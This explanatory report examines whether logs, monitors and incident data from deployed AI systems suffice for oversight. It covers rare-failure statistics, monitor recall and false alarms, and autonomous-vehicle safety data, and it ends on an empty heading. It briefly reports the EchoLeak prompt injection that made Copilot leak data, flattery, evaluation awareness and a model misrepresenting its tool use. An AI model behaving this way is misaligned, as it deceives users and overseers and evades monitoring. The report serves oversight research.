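# Whether deployed AI systems supply enough observational data for effective oversight

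## What do overseers observe of a deployed AI system, and what would be enough?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate human activity that monitors an AI system and intervenes to reduce risk. Oversight is effective, in this account, if it makes harm less likely and less severe. The overseer of a deployed system is anyone responsible for this work, whether the developer, the business that uses the system, a regulator or an outside evaluator. In a hospital that uses AI to read scans, a radiologist may correct the report on one patient, a system designer may watch for falling accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer may order retraining after patients report problems. The radiologist needs one scan and its report, while the designer needs thousands of both, along with the correct diagnoses.

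All of them depend on observational data, meaning records of what a system did in real use rather than results of tests set up to provoke a behaviour. Collecting and analysing such data is part of post-deployment monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses that term for any measurement of a system once it is at least partly in working use.

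Overseers observe a deployed AI system through logs, samples of its behaviour and incident reports. A log is an automatic record of the system's inputs, outputs, actions and their times. Samples of behaviour are usually transcripts, each the full record of one conversation or one run of a task, including any recorded reasoning. Overseers pick transcripts at random or use a monitor, a program (often itself an AI model) that reads transcripts and flags those that may show a problem. Incident reports come from anyone who notices that something went wrong, including users, companies and journalists. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, and a near miss is one that could have caused harm but did not. Laws and databases differ on which events count as incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that the EU AI Act's "serious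 incident" requires actual harm, while California's SB 53 also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer and so raises the risk of catastrophe.

### Who records what in one agent task

An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for instance by running code or sending messages. Suppose an office manager asks a purchasing agent to reorder printer toner for less than 200 euros. A software firm built the agent on a language model that it rents from a developer. The firm accesses the model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another.

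The manager's request goes first to the software firm's application, which adds the firm's standing instructions and passes everything to the company that hosts the model, often the model's developer. Both companies therefore receive the request, although customers often expect the host to treat it as private (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024, *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*). The model then produces a chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. It calls one tool to search past orders, another to open a supplier's web page and a third to place the order.

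A complete activity log would hold all of this. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the prompts, the web pages and other outside information that the model received, its reasoning, its actions, and the inputs and outputs of the surrounding code, all with timestamps and identifiers. Ordinary logs can record much less. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has draft rules for AI applications. Under its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the firm's log would typically show which agent and model ran, an identifier for the conversation, and the amount of text that went in and out. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* add the name of each tool and any error. By default, logs that follow either set of rules leave out the manager's request, the model's answer, the item ordered and the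 price, because such content is often sensitive and bulky. Firms can switch content recording on, or store the content separately under tighter access controls, but the standard does not include data on how many do.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, analyzes 998,481 tool calls made through the company's API. Anthropic's analysts could examine each call together with the conversation up to that point, but they could not reliably link separate requests into one session. In Claude Code, the company's own coding product, they could follow whole sessions.

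Often neither company has a record of the last step, the effect in the world. The supplier has the order, the bank has the payment, and the manager learns on delivery whether the toner fits the printer. Anthropic reports the same limit where the stakes are higher. It could not determine whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place, or whether a person later reviewed an action. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see every sign of harm.

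### Five oversight tasks

Overseers put these records to five uses, and each makes its own demands.

| Task | Question about the purchasing agent | What an answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a failure | Did something go wrong with this order? | A signal, such as an error, a monitor's flag or a complaint |
| Counting failures | How often does the agent order the wrong item? | The failures, and the number of orders in which one could have occurred |
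| Reconstructing an event | What happened, and in what sequence? | Messages, tool calls and their contents, with times and a common identifier |
| Explaining it | Why did the agent choose that item? | Instructions, reasoning, model version and, ideally, a way to rerun the task |
| Predicting behaviour | Will it happen next month, or with a new model? | Evidence from varied use, and grounds for expecting future use to resemble it |

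A log might have one line for each order, giving the time, the tool name "place order" and any error. If the firm logs every order, overseers can count how many ended in a technical error. They can't tell how many times the agent bought the wrong toner, because right and wrong purchases look the same in the log.

In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) states a general version of this observation for yes-or-no findings about particular events: reviewers can answer a question from a record only if the answer depends on what the record contains. A log may show that an agent sent a message and had permission to send it, without showing whether the message contained legally protected data. It may show that an action went ahead without showing whether a person had the authority and the time to stop it. Janssen derives the principle by argument and has published a plan to test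 it on three panels of experts, but no results yet. The test is hardly needed to establish the logical point, but it could show how often real records fall short and how far experts can fill the gaps from context.

AI system failures can be hard to detect because they don't always produce an error. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes a question-answering system that draws on a store of documents. After someone rebuilds the document index with a different model, the answers get worse, but the dashboards still show normal speed and error rates. People often notice failures first. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis by Yan and colleagues of incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which humans rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the cases. That figure covers only detected incidents, so it doesn't show what share both people and monitors missed.

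To estimate the base rate of a behaviour, which is how often it occurs in all the use under study, an overseer needs a denominator as well as a count. For failures, the denominator is the amount of use (conversations, runs, miles) in which a failure could have occurred. Ten wrong orders out of a hundred is a failure rate of 10%, while ten out of a million is 0.001%. A collection of incident reports, however detailed, usually has no denominator.

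An investigator reconstructing an event needs great detail about that one case. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends describing the whole trajectory of an agent incident, including message histories, connected systems and execution logs, because the step that causes harm may result from something the agent read much earlier.

Even a good reconstruction of an incident can leave its cause unknown. Researchers showed that EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an email with hidden instructions make the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues note that the public advisories describe what happened but omit the information needed to establish why the assistant complied. It may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own, or it may have distinguished them and complied anyway. The two explanations require different fixes. Predicting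 behaviour requires still more information, because the model, its tools and its users all change, and a record of last month's behaviour is evidence about next month's only to the extent that these stay similar.

### What makes data sufficient

Data are sufficient when they let an overseer reach a conclusion reliable enough to act on. This depends on six properties, whose importance varies with the task.

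The number of observations matters most for counting and predicting. If an agent orders the wrong item once in 10,000 orders, someone who reviews 500 will most likely find no mistakes. Coverage, the share of real use that is recorded and available for review, is a separate matter. Overseers can learn little about hospitals from a million small-office transcripts if the firm never stores hospital traffic, and adding more small-office transcripts does not help. Privacy commitments cause some of these gaps.

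Whether anyone can reconstruct or explain a case depends on how detailed the records are. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) asks auditors to check that logs hold the relevant inputs, outputs, model versions, settings, alerts and failures. It also calls for a set retention period and protection against alteration. That protection secures a record's integrity, meaning that it is genuine and unchanged, but cannot make up for missing detail. Janssen points out that a tamper-evident log can prove that nobody altered it and still lack the information needed to answer the question at hand.

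Knowledge of outcomes means knowing what resulted from the system's actions. Without it, the software firm can count orders but not mistakes. Often someone other than the company that keeps the log holds the outcome data, the data arrive weeks later, or nobody writes them down. The remaining property is access. A developer may hold enough data to explain a failure while a regulator has only a press statement, so the same system can supply enough data for one overseer and too little for another.

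The law sets a minimum for some of these properties. The EU AI Act requires automatic event logs for high-risk systems. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding breaches of the Act, checks that logs are kept for at least six months and counts logging only a sample of events as a gap. These duties are not yet in force. An amending regulation postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Compliance would not guarantee useful evidence either. Janssen observes that the logging article does not, on its face, require the labels and links between events that many legal findings depend on.

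### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers' tests before release can expose dangerous behaviour, but they cannot reproduce the full range of real use. Rao and colleagues note that most tests take place in controlled settings and that a model may respond differently to the same input on different occasions. Real users also bring requests, documents and combinations of tools that no tester thought of.

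In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that OpenAI later wrote that its changes "had looked beneficial individually" but may have caused the problem in combination.

Another difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected evaluations, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use. More tests of the same kind would not remove that suspicion, but records of real use would provide some direct evidence about it.

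Some facts about how people use an AI system emerge only after its release. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code let the agent work without step-by-step approval more often than newcomers did, but also interrupted it more often. Testing the model alone could not have shown this, because it concerns how people supervise the model.

### The NIST study of 2026

NIST AI 800-4, which NIST published in March 2026, is the broadest survey of what practitioners find lacking. Rao and colleagues wrote it at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the NIST unit concerned with AI measurement. The center held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside specialists and one with 157 attendees from the NIST AI Consortium. According to the study, about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies took part. The team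 also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted statements from the workshops by theme.

The result is six categories of monitoring. Functionality monitoring checks whether a system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether its service stays consistent. Human factors monitoring covers how people and the system interact. Security monitoring looks for attacks and misuse, compliance monitoring looks for breaches of rules, and large-scale impacts monitoring covers wider effects on human flourishing. Human factors made up a larger share of workshop attendees' comments than of the literature, while security made up a larger share of the literature.

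Experts described five groups of challenges that apply across the categories. They reported a lack of trusted methods and standards, and some said it was often unclear what to monitor. They also reported poor visibility into models and into the applications that other companies build on them, and said that firms share little information with each other. The pace of change strains any monitoring that depends on human reviewers. Competitive pressure gives companies weak incentives to report incidents, and money, computing power and qualified staff are in short supply. Attendees also raised several narrower problems that directly concern the properties of sufficient data. These included logs scattered across distributed infrastructure, which reduces coverage, and too few reliable reference answers for judging a system's output, which leaves outcomes unknown.

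These findings are expert opinion. The organisers did not record the workshops and worked from notes, chat logs and shared documents, so the number of comments on a topic reflects what attendees chose to raise, not how serious the gap is. The literature search stopped in June 2025, before much of the growth in long-running agents. Agreement among officials, companies and researchers is good evidence that the obstacles are real and common, but the study does not measure how much data is missing from any deployed system or how many failures went unnoticed as a result.

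## How many observations does it take to measure a rare failure?

Overseers can calculate in advance how many observations they need. The simplest calculation assumes that reviewers read a random sample of real use, that the observations are independent, and that reviewers recognise every failure. Real records rarely meet these conditions, and dependent observations and missed failures increase the number needed.

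The sample has to come from real use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) points out that a test suite designed to trigger failures does not automatically show how often they occur in operation. The paper also argues that reliability claims should specify the users and the conditions of use.

### The rule of three

Suppose that an AI system fails with probability p on each response, and that a reviewer reads n responses and finds no failures. Each response has a probability of 1 − p of being fine, so the probability that all n are fine is (1 − p)^n. A clean sample never proves that p is zero. To find the highest plausible rate, statisticians usually look for the value of p at which a clean sample would have had only a 5% chance:

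(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, means that if n independent observations contain no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

If someone checks 500 of the purchasing agent's toner orders and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 in 500. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million responses, reviewers need to check 3 million responses without finding one. At a minute per response, that is 50,000 hours of reading, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person.

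A monitor reads faster but misses some failures. If it catches a share r of them, called its recall, it detects failures at a rate of r × p, and a sample of n responses with no detections gives an upper bound on p of 3/(r × n). To support the one-in-a-million claim, an overseer needs 6 million responses with no detections if the monitor catches half of the failures, and 15 million if it catches a fifth. The overseer also has to know the recall for the failure in question. If the monitor can't recognise a certain kind of failure at all, clean results provide no evidence of how often it occurs, however many there are.

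An upper bound only rules out high rates. To estimate the rate, overseers have to find some failures. After ten failures, the 95% confidence interval for the expected count runs from about 5 to 18, so the true rate could be half the estimate or nearly double it. After 100 failures, the margin is about 20% either way, but finding that many takes around 100 million responses if the failure occurs once in a million.

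Failures that nobody has yet described are harder to rule out. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) searched about 700,000 ChatGPT responses for new kinds of misbehaviour. For a sample of that size, the rule of three gives a bound of 0.43 per 100,000. But the researchers assumed that their automated audit would reliably detect a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviours at once. These assumptions raised the lowest rate they could rule out to 2.86 per 100,000, nearly seven times as high.

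### Did an update make failures rarer?

Developers often want to know whether a change to a model has worked. Suppose the old version fails once in 100,000 responses and the new version half as often. Chance affects the number of failures in any sample, so a small difference between the two versions' failure counts is weak evidence that the change worked.

Researchers usually set two standards for such a comparison. A significance level of 5% means that if the update changed nothing, they would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that if the update really halved the rate, they would detect this 80% of the time. To meet both standards, the expected difference between the two rates must be about 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power). For small rates p₁ and p₂, the number of responses needed from each version is then

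n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

With rates of 1 and 0.5 in 100,000, n is about 4.7 million per version. On average, reviewers would find 47 failures in the old version and 23.5 in the new one. The standard error of the difference is the square root of 47 + 23.5, or 8.4, so the difference of 23.5 is 2.8 times its standard error, as required.

The number of failures needed stays the same however rare they are, so the number of responses grows in proportion to their rarity.

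| Failure rate | Failure-free responses needed to show that the rate is no higher | Responses needed to estimate the rate to within about 20% | Responses needed per version to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100 million | 47 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 100 billion | 47 billion |

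Smaller improvements are much harder to confirm. If an update cuts a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 by a fifth, detecting the change takes about 35 million responses per version. A developer that replaces its models every few months may never review enough responses from each version to learn whether a modest fix worked.

### Why related conversations count for less

The responses within one conversation share a user, a topic and a history, so if one goes wrong the next is more likely to go wrong too. Zhao lists conversation history and the state of the service among the things that can make observations dependent. Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect:

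design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of observations in each group, such as a conversation, and ρ is the correlation between two observations in the same group. The formula comes from the variance of a group's total. If each observation has variance σ², the individual variances add up to mσ², and the covariances between pairs add m(m − 1)ρσ². Together these equal mσ² times the design effect. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would be equally informative.

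Suppose that 3 million clean responses come from 150,000 conversations with 20 responses each, and that ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the effective sample size is 625,000. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 4.8 in a million rather than 1 in a million. If ρ were 1, all the responses in a conversation would succeed or fail together, and the effective sample size would be 150,000.

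Groups can be much larger than a single conversation. A business customer might send 10,000 near-identical automated requests, and a correlation of just 0.01 between them would give a design effect of about 101. There is some evidence that failures cluster in this way. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) shows that when researchers vary the details of school maths problems, a small set of inputs accounts for a disproportionate share of a model's errors. An overseer who can review only a fixed number of messages therefore learns more by reading a few from each of many users than by reading many from each of a few users.

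### A million false alarms

Monitors also flag harmless responses. Suppose a system gives a billion responses, of which 100 are real failures. A monitor with 90% recall catches 90 of them. If its false-positive rate (the share of harmless responses that it flags) is 0.1%, it also raises about a million false alarms, so only about one flag in 11,000 is real. For half of the flags to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 11 million.

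A second monitor could screen the flags. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave 81 real failures among about 1,000 false alarms, which people could read in a few days. But its mistakes probably wouldn't be independent. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that even separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Two monitors may well misjudge the same ambiguous responses.

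An overseer who only wants the failure rate might try to subtract the false alarms instead of reading them. Epidemiologists do this when a medical test is imperfect, using the Rogan–Gladen correction. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it from the two sources of positive results. Applied to a monitor, the flag rate equals recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate). Solving for the true rate gives

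true rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

In the example, the flag rate is 0.00100009, and the formula correctly gives a failure rate of about one in 10 million. But this requires the overseer to know the monitor's false-positive rate almost exactly. If the overseer believes the rate is 0.099% instead of 0.1%, the formula gives more than 11,000 failures instead of 100. If the overseer believes it is 0.101%, the result is negative, and analysts would normally report it as zero.

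*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the correction requires unbiased estimates of the test's accuracy in the application at hand. Getting them is not feasible here because there are only 90 real flags per billion responses. Reviewers would have to check more than 120 billion harmless responses just to reduce the standard error of the false-positive rate to that size.

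When failures are much rarer than false alarms, reviewers therefore have to check the flags themselves. Suppose they read all million flagged responses and confirm 90 failures. To estimate how many the monitor missed, they read another million responses at random from the 999 million it did not flag, and find no failures. By the rule of three, the monitor could still have missed up to about 3,000. The reviewers then know only that the total is between 90 and about 3,100. To lower the upper bound on missed failures to 100, they would have to read 30 million unflagged responses without finding a failure.

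Human reviewers make mistakes too, especially on difficult cases. *From Alarms to Probabilities* (2026), a study of detecting anomalies in industrial vibration data, applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to its reviewers. It assumes a reviewer false-positive rate of 5–10% for groups of clear or ordinary cases, but the rate was 57.9% in a blind test on the hardest cases. A single error rate for all reviewed transcripts would hide such differences.

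### The limits of failure-free operation

Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear plants have long faced the same problem. A common requirement for critical systems in airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this requirement is reasonable because it implies roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Showing that a system meets it is difficult.

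In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait an average of 114 years, and one failure would still be too few for a precise estimate.

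Butler and Finelli also considered reliability growth models, which predict the reliability of a program's final version from how much it improves as programmers fix bugs. They fitted a trend to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six stages of debugging. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second.

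Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief and updates it as evidence arrives. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the system, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing, after t₀ hours without failure, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 and only a 9% chance of another 10,000. To have a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer must already have seen a billion. Observers who start out confident need less testing, but most of their confidence then comes from their prior belief, which needs its own justification. Littlewood and Strigini found that good development methods, the record of similar products and mathematical proofs, even combined, could not justify enough confidence for the most demanding requirements.

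Popular AI services have an advantage over aircraft software because they are used much more. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) notes that people query language models billions of times a day. At that volume, the 3 billion failure-free responses needed to support a one-in-a-billion claim could accumulate within days. (Driverless cars are closer to the aircraft case, because each mile takes time to drive.) But it is hard to establish that a chatbot's responses were free of failure. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) made this point about software in general when they returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubts shifted to whether the test set-up was realistic and whether the program that judged the answers was right.

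In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini warned that a faulty fix can make a system worse by any amount, so we can be confident in a fix only after a new period of failure-free use. A new version of a language model changes far more than a typical bug fix does, so it needs such a period even more.

What an overseer can show depends on the system, the claim, the confidence required and the budget for testing, so there is no universal limit. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that others had credited them with fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. For AI failures that are tolerable at one in 10,000, an overseer needs 30,000 observations without a failure, a number that a team of reviewers could easily check.

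### Forecasting from a smaller sample

Overseers who can't observe enough use to see a failure may be able to extrapolate from near-failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) does this by measuring each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces the behaviour in question. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 9,999 times and harmful instructions once. Queries with elicitation probabilities of one in 10,000 and one in a billion both look safe in an ordinary test, but measuring the probabilities shows how close each comes to failure.

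The more queries a model receives, the higher the elicitation probability of the riskiest one tends to be. Jones and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of this highest probability often shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. They expected this pattern from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries typically has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 typically has a probability of one in 10,000. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 13.8 and 9.2, so a tenfold increase in queries multiplies the negative logarithm by two-thirds. If the pattern continues, it falls to 6.1 for 10,000 queries and 4.1 for 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 0.2% and 1.7%. The researchers estimated the trend from the ten highest values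 in each evaluation set.

In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues used sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, across four Claude models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

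The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. The team also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across as many as 500,000 queries. Forecasts made from 1,000 evaluation queries were off by about twentyfold on average. Developers can use such forecasts as a warning that a danger is likely to appear with wider use, but the forecasts are too rough to certify that a failure rate is below a strict limit.

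To save computing power, most of the experiments measured the probability of a single harmful sentence, although a model could convey the same information in many other ways. A smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any answer that contained a key term, and the forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average.

The method mainly assumes that evaluation queries and later queries come from the same distribution, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt and users find new applications. It also assumes that the rest of the tail can be extrapolated from the ten riskiest queries in the evaluation. If none of those queries involves the cause of a failure, the trend won't reflect that failure. The pattern is also untested at the scale of a billion-query service, because the largest deployments in the experiments were less than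 a thousandth of that size.

A mismatch between the test and real use can matter more than sample size. Williams and colleagues replayed earlier ChatGPT conversations using GPT-5.4 to predict how often the model would misbehave after release. For "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the rate in real use was 35.2. They attributed the gap mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which a larger sample from the same simulation would not have removed.

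### Sampling where failures are likely

Researchers can also reduce the number of observations they need by using importance sampling. They draw responses from an altered model that fails more often, then weight each response by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the altered one.

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered model gives it half the time. Each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 500 samples from the altered model, about 250 are harmful, so the estimated rate for the original model is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or the correct one in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would have a 95% chance of producing no harmful answers.

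Angell and colleagues created such altered models by adjusting the internal activity of five open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, to make harmful answers more likely. On tests of misuse and misalignment, this method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The researchers also found that Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave each one a single answer, built from its most likely words. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had complied at least once with 74%.

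The estimated risk also depended on how a request was worded. For one request about demeaning someone because of their gender, a harmless-looking paraphrase raised the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk across a whole population of users. The method also requires a reliable automated judge of harm and access to the model's weights, which most outside overseers lack.

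Other methods reach a rare event in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme responses, generate variations on them and repeat. If each stage keeps the top tenth, six stages reach an event with a probability of one in a million. They studied answers that run far too long and needed as few as 200 evaluations. Because the method uses only prompts and responses, it works on closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they caution that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

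*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea within a single response, repeatedly shifting the sampling budget toward partly written answers that seem likely to end in failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* concentrates on failure-prone inputs instead, and estimates error rates of 0.01–0.1% with a relative standard error of about 1%. At 0.01%, ordinary random sampling would need about 100 million answers for the same precision.

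These techniques can fail without any obvious sign. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested several on events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some methods never found an example and returned an estimate of zero, while others gave estimates that were consistently too high. The tests used very small models, with one to four layers, so that the estimates could be compared with known probabilities, which aren't available for large models.

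For overseers who work from logs, the closest equivalent is stratified sampling, in which they review more transcripts from suspicious groups and weight the results to correct for this. Williams and colleagues suggest it for failures that their method would miss. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of a million. In the earlier example of a billion responses, a reviewer who reads 100,000 of the monitor's flags can expect to find about nine real failures, while 100,000 responses chosen at random would most likely contain none. This helps only with failures that the monitor can recognise. Williams and colleagues add that even a well-targeted sample of old conversations may not reveal failures that come with a new model's abilities if those conversations never called on those abilities.

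## Have driverless cars and medical AI produced enough data to judge their safety?

Driverless cars provide the best available test of these calculations in practice. Since 2021, their US operators have had to report crashes to a federal regulator, and the largest operator also publishes how far its cars drive. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports on medical devices that use AI through an older system, but those reports can be used to answer far fewer questions about safety.

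### How many miles are enough?

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. A fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

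The two researchers also calculated the mileage for stricter claims and for more common outcomes.

| What the fleet has to show (95% confidence) | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if it is about this high | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
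| A rate 20% lower than this, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. At the time, Google's 55 test cars had covered only about 1.3 million miles. But a large commercial service can drive enough miles to meet the injury targets, and it needs fewer miles if its cars are much safer than human drivers rather than 20% safer.

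### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo, a robotaxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

The crash counts come from reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current rules. They cover crashes in which the driving system was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. Operators must report such a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. They report less serious crashes monthly, usually only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

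For its comparison with human drivers, Waymo uses police crash records and traffic estimates from the same areas, limited to passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use. Dense districts have more crashes, so Waymo weights each district by its share of the company's driving.

Crash rates also depend on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has done no worse than either of them. Dividing human crashes by human miles would make people look almost twice as safe as they are, so Waymo counts crashed vehicles per mile for both human drivers and its robotaxis.

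NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for this, but does not adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
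| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

The counts can be calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals allow for chance in the number of Waymo crashes but treat the human rate as known. Although Waymo had only three serious crashes, chance can't explain the difference, because human drivers would have had so many more.

Errors in the estimated human crash rate are a bigger worry than chance, but they would have to be very large to account for the reduction in injury crashes. Without adjusting for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74%.

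Some of the reduction in injuries comes from robotaxis having nobody inside between trips, rather than from better driving. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes of driverless cars from several companies with crashes of human-driven cars. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. These percentages measure how often a crash causes injury, not how often cars crash. Waymo's airbag figures are better evidence on driving because its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Those figures show the same 82% reduction.

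Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in *Rise of the machines* (2026). They read operators' descriptions of crashes and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 22% of 736 crashes met this standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places.

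Waymo's crash rate ranged from 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin. But the Austin figure is based on only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. Smart Cities Dive gives the average human rate for the four cities as 4.06 crashes per million miles, which works out to about two crashes over that distance. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there.

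This check was not fully independent, because the mileage and the crash descriptions both came from the company. Descriptions can leave out important facts. Jang had a language model judge from the text alone whether each crash was serious enough to report to the police. Among crashes in which an airbag deployed, the model wrongly classed 18% as too minor to report, in every case because the operator's description did not mention the airbag. Teoh and colleagues read every description by hand, a method they call "unsustainable" as fleets grow.

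### What Waymo's miles cannot settle

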